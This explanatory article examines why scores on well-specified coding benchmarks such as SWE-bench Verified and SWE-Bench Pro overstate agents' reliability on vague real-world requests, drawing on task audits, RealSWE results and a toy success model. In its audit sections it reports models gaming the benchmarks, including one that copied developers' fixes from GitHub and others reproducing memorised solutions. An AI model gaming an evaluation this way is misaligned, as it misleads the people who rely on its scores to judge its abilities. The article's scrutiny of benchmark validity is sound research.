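# Why AI benchmark scores on well-specified tasks overpredict reliability on vague real-world problems

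## What a benchmark score measures and what a vague request leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks have steered the field for decades. In 1987, a speech-to-text benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the AI systems of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, and funding dried up. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and funding returned, as Quanta Magazine recounted in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Most new benchmarks test large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and agents (language models that act in several steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a file system).

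Most benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. People at work often leave out a goal, a constraint or a standard because it seems obvious to them, so a system with an excellent score may produce something they cannot use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

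### The parts of a benchmark task

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines several useful terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context, runs its tools and controls when it stops. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, regardless of what the agent reports. For example, if an agent reports booking a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation.

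*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presents 164 simple, handwritten coding tasks that each fit on half a page. Each task gives the model the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. The grader runs an average of 7.7 small tests per task on the code the model returns.

Tasks for agents start from a whole software project. For example, a curve-fitting function in the Python package Seaborn mishandled missing values, and the bug became a task in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that in tasks like this the model receives the text of the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the developer's repair or the tests that came with it. The agent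 reads files, runs code and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests: those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks that succeed.

Before they accept a task, the builders check that its tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's repair, as *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes. This proves that at least one right answer exists and that the grader accepts it. It is less certain that the grader accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) shows an incorrect patch that passed the seaborn tests, which covered only the case where both inputs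 have missing values. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of tasks in less common programming languages, reports both kinds of mistake. On one task, the tests had rejected three valid patches for not copying an incidental choice in the developer's version. On another, they had accepted a patch that left five instances of the problem in place. The builders were able to fix both sets of tests because the task description settled what the code was supposed to do.

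### What a colleague leaves out

A colleague, by contrast, might write, "this crashes on empty input, fix it." An agent can reproduce the crash and stop it, but the message doesn't specify what the function should do instead. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) contains sample bug reports for training coding agents. In one, an empty string should produce an empty list. In another, the program should accept the empty string as valid input. Anthropic's guide has an invented task in which a login form must reject an empty password and add an entry to the security log. An agent that returned an empty list in all three programs would stop every crash but produce the correct behavior in only one.

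The colleague's message is underspecified, meaning it lacks information that the right result depends on. A detail is outcome-critical if the system consistently fails the task without it. Ambiguity is a different defect, in which a request has more than one reasonable reading. "Delete the last entry" is ambiguous if new entries go to the top of the list. Longer documents can be ambiguous too. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about how the system should handle edge cases.

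Many gaps are harmless. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* notes that a benchmark's bug report may leave out the cause of the bug. A capable agent can still find the cause in the code. What the colleague wants is partly in the code too, since neighbouring functions may all treat empty input the same way. A good engineer would look there before asking, but sometimes only the colleague knows the answer.

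Benchmark builders treat such gaps as faults and remove them. Anthropic advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a result. In its example, from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests required a specific file path. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a logically perfect solution fails because the hidden tests call a function by a name the model was never given. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) rewrote the instructions in their customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, until only one outcome was possible, for instance by stating how the customer wanted to pay.

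This edit is sound practice, since a failure caused by a secret file path doesn't measure skill. But it also removes every case where a customer forgets to mention the payment method and the agent has to notice. Brand and Denain write that the selection of bug reports leaves clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, which is "not the messy reality most engineers face".

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) separates the ability, the task and the scoring rule. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is reasoning in several steps, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the rule is an exact match with the right number. Doubting that word problems represent reasoning in general means doubting the benchmark's construct validity. The paper's review of 445 language-model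 benchmarks found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of validity. Validity also depends on the claim, so a high score on tidy bug reports may be good evidence that an agent can repair a clearly described bug but poor evidence that it can do what colleagues ask.

### One success and many

Reliability here means how consistently a system gives acceptable results across repeated attempts and different wordings. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer who types "end my plan" should get as good a result as one who types "cancel my subscription".

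Two measures capture opposite sides of repetition. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them, a tester runs n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c that pass. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, Chen and colleagues compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

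and Yao and colleagues compute

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

each averaged over all tasks. Suppose an agent passes three attempts out of four. Any pair of attempts then contains a success, so pass@2 is 100%, but only three of the six possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. The measures drift apart quickly. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

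Pass@k overstates how well a system will handle vague requests because it assumes that someone can pick out the attempt that worked, and a person who writes "fix it" has no hidden tests to do that with. Chen and colleagues note that the measure corresponds to a choice by an oracle that already knows the tests. Their best model, now long obsolete, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the hidden tests to choose an attempt, but 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

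Much newer systems still give inconsistent results when they repeat a task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, with five runs of each task and five rewordings. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0, so a high score can mean consistent failure and should be read alongside accuracy. Sensitivity to rewording also varied a lot between models. Each rewording kept the full meaning of the original, so these results do not cover requests with something missing.

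### Ranking systems and predicting success

*AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, distinguishes between researchers, who use benchmark scores to learn which changes improve a model, and developers, who use them to decide which system to build into a product. Researchers can learn a lot from a ranking, but someone about to hand real work to a system also needs to predict how often it will succeed at that work, because even the top-ranked system can fail too often to be worth using.

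Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", has built a theory around this difference. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the usual complaints: competition invites gaming, model builders tune their systems to the test, and results transfer badly to the real world. In an essay of the same title, Hardt accepts all of these complaints but argues that benchmarks still drove decades of progress because model rankings replicate even though absolute scores do not. Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset from noisy web images, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on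 it from scratch, and got the same order. Accuracy, however, varied from dataset to dataset, even between similar ones.

For language models, even rankings carry over less reliably from one benchmark to another. Nobody outside the company knows what a model saw in training, and a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) measures the effect across 24 benchmarks and 61 models with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Average agreement between benchmarks was 0.52 under ordinary testing and 0.76 when every model first received the same task-specific training. Hardt adds that when a benchmark merges many tasks into one ranking, including a few weak models can change the order of the leaders. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise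 in agentic coding evals*, the computing resources of the test environment alone moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between the top systems.

If Hardt is right, the percentage score is the part of a benchmark result that transfers least well to other settings. An 80% score would then be an unreliable guide to the share of a user's requests a model can handle, even if every request were as complete as a benchmark task.

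### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows how missing details could widen the gap. Every number in it is invented. Let p be the agent's chance of success when it has full information, and v the share of requests that lack one outcome-critical detail. Let a be the chance that the agent asks for the detail, and g the chance that it guesses right when it does not ask. A complete request succeeds with probability p. An incomplete one succeeds only if the agent gets the detail, by asking or by luck, and then does the work properly. Expected success is

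(1 − v)p + vp[a + (1 − a)g].

With p = 0.8, v = 0.4, a = 0.2 and g = 0.3, complete requests contribute 0.48 to the success rate and incomplete ones 0.14, for a total of 0.62 instead of 0.80. The chance of five independent successes in a row falls from 33% to 9%.

The formula rearranges to p[1 − v(1 − a)(1 − g)], where the subtracted product is the share of requests in which the detail is missing, the agent does not ask, and it guesses wrong. Here that share is about 22%, and raising p alone cannot reduce it.

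| Case | Success per request | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All requests complete | 0.80 | 33% |
| Vague requests, numbers as above | 0.62 | 9% |
| Same, but flawless work (p = 1) | 0.78 | 28% |
| Same, but the agent asks four times in five (a = 0.8) | 0.76 | 25% |

With these numbers, better asking helps nearly as much as perfect skill would. It can also change which agent ranks higher. An agent with p = 0.85 that asks one time in ten reaches 0.64, while an agent with p = 0.80 that asks six times in ten reaches 0.71, even though a benchmark of complete tasks would rank the first agent higher.

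This crude model assumes that asking a question has no downside and always brings a correct answer, and that vague requests are otherwise no harder than complete ones. It ignores the user's chance to spot a wrong guess and send the work back, which would reduce the loss, and it counts a harmless slip the same as a deleted database. The 9% chance of five successes also applies only to five different requests. If someone repeats one request five times and the agent makes the same guess each time, the chance is about 25%, because the failures tend to occur together.

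The largest omission is in p, which counts whatever the grader accepts. A patch can pass every test and still be code that the project's maintainers would refuse, because it ignores standards that appear in neither the tests nor the request. If seven in ten passing results met those standards (another invented figure), the 0.62 would drop to 0.43.

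## How the SWE-bench coding tests removed vagueness

SWE-bench is a family of coding tests built from real requests to open-source projects. The original appeared in 2023. A program cannot fairly grade responses to vague requests, so SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset released in 2024, removed them. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set released by another team in 2025, rewrote vague requests for the same reason.

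### Grading by the original fix

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) and changed the project's test files. They then dropped those without at least one test that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

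This process needed little human work, so it could produce many tasks. But it did not check whether someone who had read only the issue could know what the tests require. An issue often starts a long discussion between users and maintainers. The developer who writes the tests has followed that discussion, while the agent sees only the original issue.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent has to decide whether this is a bug. If it is, the agent could reasonably fix it by making the setting work or by removing it. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning. The warning must match the maintainers' exact wording, including two version numbers, which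 they settled in a discussion the agent cannot read. The test therefore leaves almost no room for solutions that differ from the developer's, although Jimenez and colleagues had wanted to allow them.

### Throwing out the vague issues

To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the issue was too underspecified to be a fair test and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant a severe problem. OpenAI used the harshest of the three developers' ratings on each question, so a single developer could remove a task.

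The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The figures are high because one developer's vote was enough to flag a task. OpenAI conceded that the filter was probably overzealous, but it preferred losing some good tasks to keeping bad ones.

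With the best harness that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. OpenAI checked whether Verified was simply easier and found that success also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. It concluded that the original benchmark had underestimated what models could do.

That is a fair conclusion about clearly described bugs. But the filter removed both tasks with clear requests but unfair tests and tasks with requests that were too vague. Developers can't drop vague requests at work. Neither score measures how well GPT-4o handled vague issues, because a failed test on those tasks could mean a bad guess about what the user wanted or a good fix with the wrong wording.

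The filter also changed the mix of work. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in Verified are bug fixes, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. They note that the filter removed some loosely scoped issues that an engineer with more context might have solved.

### Writing the missing details in

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, was designed to have larger tasks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the developers' solutions average 107 lines across four files. Developers often write little about such changes. One change to an email program came with only the line "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The task writers expanded this into a full report, in which they described the failure, gave steps to reproduce it, listed the contact fields that the importer must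 read and specified that it must ignore unknown ones.

They then added a list of requirements based on the tests. If a test checks for an exact log message, the requirements include that message. If the tests call new functions, another section gives each function's name, location, inputs and outputs. The writers tried to specify behavior without revealing the code.

One task adds Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online catalog. The requirements state that if a search for one ISBN returns more than one book, the program must log a warning and skip the entry. The agent therefore doesn't have to notice the problem or decide how to handle it. A developer without that instruction might reasonably have taken the first match or asked the maintainers.

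When Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements and function details, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions, while agents with more freedom produce more varied ones. That probably explains a large part of the drop, but some agents may also have built something no maintainer would have wanted. The scores don't distinguish those failures from valid solutions that the tests rejected.

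Deng and colleagues write that they test whether models can carry out a change described in detail, "rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity". They acknowledge that real software tasks can be underspecified and call the version without requirements "potentially interesting".

### Why OpenAI retired Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or the benchmark itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, 16% of the whole benchmark.

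In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker Pylint import a function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug, but the developer's change fixed three and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

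OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model was trained on a benchmark's tasks or answers. SWE-bench uses public projects that many companies train their models on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models over as many as 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced a developer's fix or details of the task text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

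Contamination matters most when the request is incomplete. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter. A model given a vague request about a company's private code has no such help, because its training data contains no published answer.

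OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hard for o3. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 tasks in Verified. They gave two language models each task's issue and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks already known to be good or flawed, this method caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of Verified. In mid-2025, Brand and Denain had estimated from a smaller sample that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

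The 30 best systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests can also accept incorrect patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Counting every newly accepted patch as correct would raise scores by up to 12 percentage points.

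### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice about five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Ganhotra (2026) dates that audit to July 2026 in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

Scores on the 731 public tasks of Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that increase probably came from a larger spending budget rather than better models. The 23.3% matches the score Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium effort with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the same limit and 41.8% in their main results.

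OpenAI began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews:

- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

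OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any flaws in those would add to the total.

Some gaps in a prompt are harmless because the rest of the project fills them, so the investigating agents needed the code to rule those out. OpenAI counted a prompt as underspecified only if the tests enforced a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer. The other three main types of flaw were overly strict tests, which enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't give; low-coverage tests, which check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass; and misleading prompts, which point the model toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task in which the prompt asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

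In the February audit, OpenAI had called the underspecified prompts "wide tests". Both terms refer to a test that checks something the prompt leaves out, but the new term describes it as a fault in the prompt. OpenAI did not name a replacement for Pro, but asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

### Errors in both directions

A score of 80.3% needs explaining if 30% of the tasks were broken. The agent-assisted review found that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had low-coverage tests, which make a task easier. About 23% had flaws that could make correct work fail. An agent that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 77%, which is below 80.3%.

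Agents can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing what the developer did. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine, and nearly all the top systems passed them anyway. Agents can also copy the developer's solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that did this from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. When the researchers blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of them. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because of similar copying.

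Weak tests also raise scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that Verified had accepted from its top 30 systems, and all 30 systems changed rank. Maintainers may still reject a patch that resolves the issue, as METR discusses in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random and had a language model judge the patches. Datacurve estimated that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, so it has an interest in the result, but the 24% is in line with OpenAI's findings.

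Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro and published the defects they found. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and counted each of these once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
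| Grading software or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Lowers them |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Raises them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

These errors don't reliably cancel out. How much a system gains from memory or copying depends on its training and internet access, while a strict test penalizes any system whose wording happens to differ from the wording the test requires.

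### Fair grading and realistic requests

A hidden test is fair only if the instructions or the accompanying code specify the behavior it checks. Dan and colleagues therefore required the instructions to state any behavior that the developer's fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the developer implemented it. For example, the instructions for a task from the security scanner Vuls were to fall back on a directory name. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test checked for "Sample". The repaired instructions include removing the suffix.

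To check their edits to the flagged tasks, Dan and colleagues gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix. They kept an edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. On the 642 tasks in the new version, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems they list scored 87.2%.

Agents can evidently do nearly all of this work once someone has specified the required result. But 23 engineers spent 404 hours making the instructions that specific. In ordinary use, the person making the request has to do this, and may not know which details matter.

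Builders can also give away much of the solution by adding too many details. One instruction in the original Pro told the agent which block of code to change in which function. When a test checks for something that only the developer's own code would contain, stating that requirement in the task reveals the answer, and Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an effort to repair SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the same format, by adding missing requirements without leaking the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

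The other option is to leave the gap in the request and not grade it. According to the research group Epoch AI, Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks written from scratch, with graders that check what the program does instead of how its code is written. *TestJack* (2026) still classifies 29 of those prompts as underspecified. In each, the model solution meets a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. Most of the models with passing attempts ignored that requirement and weren't penalized. This is fair to the agents, but they get no credit for noticing the gap.

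Benchmark builders can fill in a missing detail, discard the task or leave the detail ungraded. All three make the grading fairer, but none tests whether the agent would have noticed the gap. The agent couldn't ask about it anyway, because these benchmarks have no user to answer. Vague requests conflict with fair grading here because a single finished patch is graded against fixed tests. A benchmark could keep the request vague and still grade fairly if the agent could question someone who had the missing detail.

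### An audit trail for scores

Ganhotra argues for the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would also report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for it. The same rules would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

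Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic put footnotes about possible memorization next to their coding scores when they launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI released its developers' ratings of individual tasks in 2024, but Ganhotra found no such labels for the later audits. Outsiders need those labels to exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a score.

A company choosing a coding agent could compare the audit trail's list of unstated details with its own staff's requests to see how often they leave out the same details. The audit trail would not show how an agent handles a vague request.

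## The same coding task with the request a user would write

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 381 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task twice, once with the benchmark's description and once with the kind of short message a developer would type, with the same tests grading both results. On average, the models' solve rate was 6.4 percentage points lower with the short messages.

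### What developers type

The short requests imitate real ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions between open-source developers and coding agents such as Claude Code. The developers chose to install a tool that records their sessions and stores them with their public code. The collection held almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. Kim and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of 5,851.

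They took the first message of each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. They then removed 871, most of them written by software, and studied the remaining 718.

They sorted the contents into categories based on GitHub's issue templates. A bug report can contain the problem, the desired behavior, steps to reproduce the problem, the environment (such as the operating system and software versions) and additional information. A feature request can contain the requested feature, the motivation for it and additional information. GPT-5.4 applied these labels to the 718 messages and to 1,229 task descriptions from the two benchmarks.

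In 88% of the real requests, the developer gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with extra information such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were limited to this.

| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark descriptions that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behavior (bugs) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bugs) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment (bugs) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
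| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

These figures describe what people write, but agents often start with more. The messages that Kim and colleagues excluded include 523 plans that Claude Code produced in its planning mode, a third of the 1,589. An agent that starts from such a plan probably has far more detail than one that starts from a developer's own first message. The sample also consists of early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions in the September release come from the project that develops the recording tool.

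### One bug report, cut down

To make the short versions, Kim and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 assign each line of a benchmark description to a category without changing the text. They needed tasks with every category filled so that they could remove any category. They found 302 such tasks and added environment details to another 101 bug reports that were missing only those details. Quality checks removed 22 tasks, which left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

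GPT-5.4 then reworded the text as casual, direct instructions but kept code, error messages and file paths intact. In the final benchmark, 278 requests describe only the problem or feature and 103 include more information, roughly the same mix as in SWE-chat. The hidden tests stayed the same.

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. In the original report, *glossary duplicate term with a different case*, williamdes (2020) described a glossary with separate entries for "MySQL" and "mysql". Sphinx treated the second as a duplicate.

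| Part of the request | Original report | RealSWE version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The title and Sphinx's warning about a duplicate term | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", and the same warning |
| Desired behavior | "MySQL != mysql term right ?" | Removed |
| Steps to reproduce | Commands to download a project and build its documentation | Removed |
| Environment | Unix, Python 3.6, Sphinx 3.0.0 | Removed |
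| Additional information | The error appeared a few hours ago, perhaps with a new release | Removed |

The question about MySQL was the only statement of what Sphinx should do. Without it, an agent might reasonably merge the two entries and silence the warning.

The full report also had a gap. The maintainer's first fix, which the benchmark uses, made glossary terms case-sensitive. This unintentionally broke links in other projects where the text capitalized a term differently from the glossary. The maintainer's second fix made Sphinx look for an exact match before ignoring case. Neither version of the request mentions those links, and the hidden tests accept the first fix, so an agent given either version could pass and still break other people's documentation.

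### Results for seven models

Kim and colleagues ran each model three times on both versions, with the same simple harness and a limit of 100 steps.

| Model | Original score | Score with short requests | Change on bug fixes (points) | Change on features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
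| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

On average, the models lost 13.6% of their original score. By the formula given earlier, that would mean about one request in seven lacked a detail the agent needed and failed to guess.

Scores on bug fixes fell by 9.1 points on average and scores on features by 3.7. A feature request has to describe what the user wants, so even a short one contains most of the desired behavior. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks probably kept even more. Kim and colleagues merged that benchmark's detailed requirements into each description before splitting it up, and many of those requirements would count as part of the requested feature. They also still gave agents the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call. When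 Deng and colleagues removed both kinds of help from Pro, GPT-5's score fell by two-thirds.

The ranking changed less than the scores. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing two models that had led it by a point or less. The other models kept their order relative to one another. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.81, which fits Hardt's argument that rankings transfer better than absolute scores. But even a small change can matter to a buyer, because Qwen3.7 Plus, second in the original ranking, costs about 2.5 times as much per task as MiMo V2.5 Pro.

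### Which details mattered

Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models while removing one category after another from the bug reports. Removing the additional information, the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered the average success rate by a total of 1.8 points, which is within the noise. Removing the desired behavior as well lowered it by another 8.0 points, from about 54% to 46%, with each model losing between 7 and 9 points.

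Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, and the other three models lost less than 3 each. Casual wording alone made no difference to bug-fix scores on average and lowered feature scores by 1.8 points, which could be chance.

Kim and colleagues count error output as part of the problem and keep it in every version, so their results don't show that developers can leave out error messages. The steps to reproduce a bug may add little once the agent has the error and can run the code, and it can look up the software versions with a command.

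In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did remove error messages, and found a much larger drop. They had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues without one to three kinds of information, and one model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages had the strongest association with success, followed by details of how to implement the fix and then expected behavior, but this order is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Their agent used a 36-billion-parameter model and had at most 30 steps, so it had less chance to find the missing information itself.

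### What the agent can find in the code

Agents still solve 46% of the bugs when they have little more than a description of the problem, because much of the missing information is in the project's code and documentation.

*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system with a separate first stage for low-quality issue descriptions. An agent called the Explorer searches the code for the likely location of the bug, traces which functions call one another, and writes a summary for the agents that will repair and test the code. Without that summary, those agents might use up their budget searching before they edit anything.

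Kim and colleagues suggest that their agents also made up for missing details by exploring more. If so, they needed little extra exploration. Six of the seven models took more steps with the short requests, but only about one more per task, and their costs rose by 6.2% on average. An agent has to read the relevant code to fix a bug anyway, so it may find the missing detail there.

The agents may also have remembered some of the developers' fixes, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. RealSWE cannot separate what the agents remembered from what they found by exploring, so the drop in score on a company's private code could be larger than 6.4 points.

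Even a thorough search of the code can leave a choice open. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) examines attempts that narrowly failed and attributes the failures to a lack of skill rather than missing facts about the project. In one attempt, the tests required the program to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent had it retry after a failure. A sentence from the user could have settled that choice, even if more facts about the code might not have.

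### How far the result carries

RealSWE tested seven models, which did not include the strongest of late 2026. The better models among the seven did not lose a smaller share of their score. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 15% and MiniMax M3 lost 12%. But all seven solved between 34% and 54% of the original tasks, and a much stronger model might also be much better at inferring what a developer wants.

With the original descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the 381 tasks and 63.0% of the tasks that Kim and colleagues left out, so the selection was not skewed toward easy tasks. But the descriptions of the selected tasks were unusually complete, so they had more information to lose than those of a typical benchmark task.

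The requests are also longer than "fix it" suggests, averaging 1,417 characters, compared with 1,427 in SWE-chat and between 1,672 and 2,776 in four other coding benchmarks. But a few long messages full of pasted code or logs can raise an average, and one RealSWE request is a single sentence asking for a "skip-checks" option in the web framework Django. The average fall may understate the fall for requests that short, since it also covers much longer ones.

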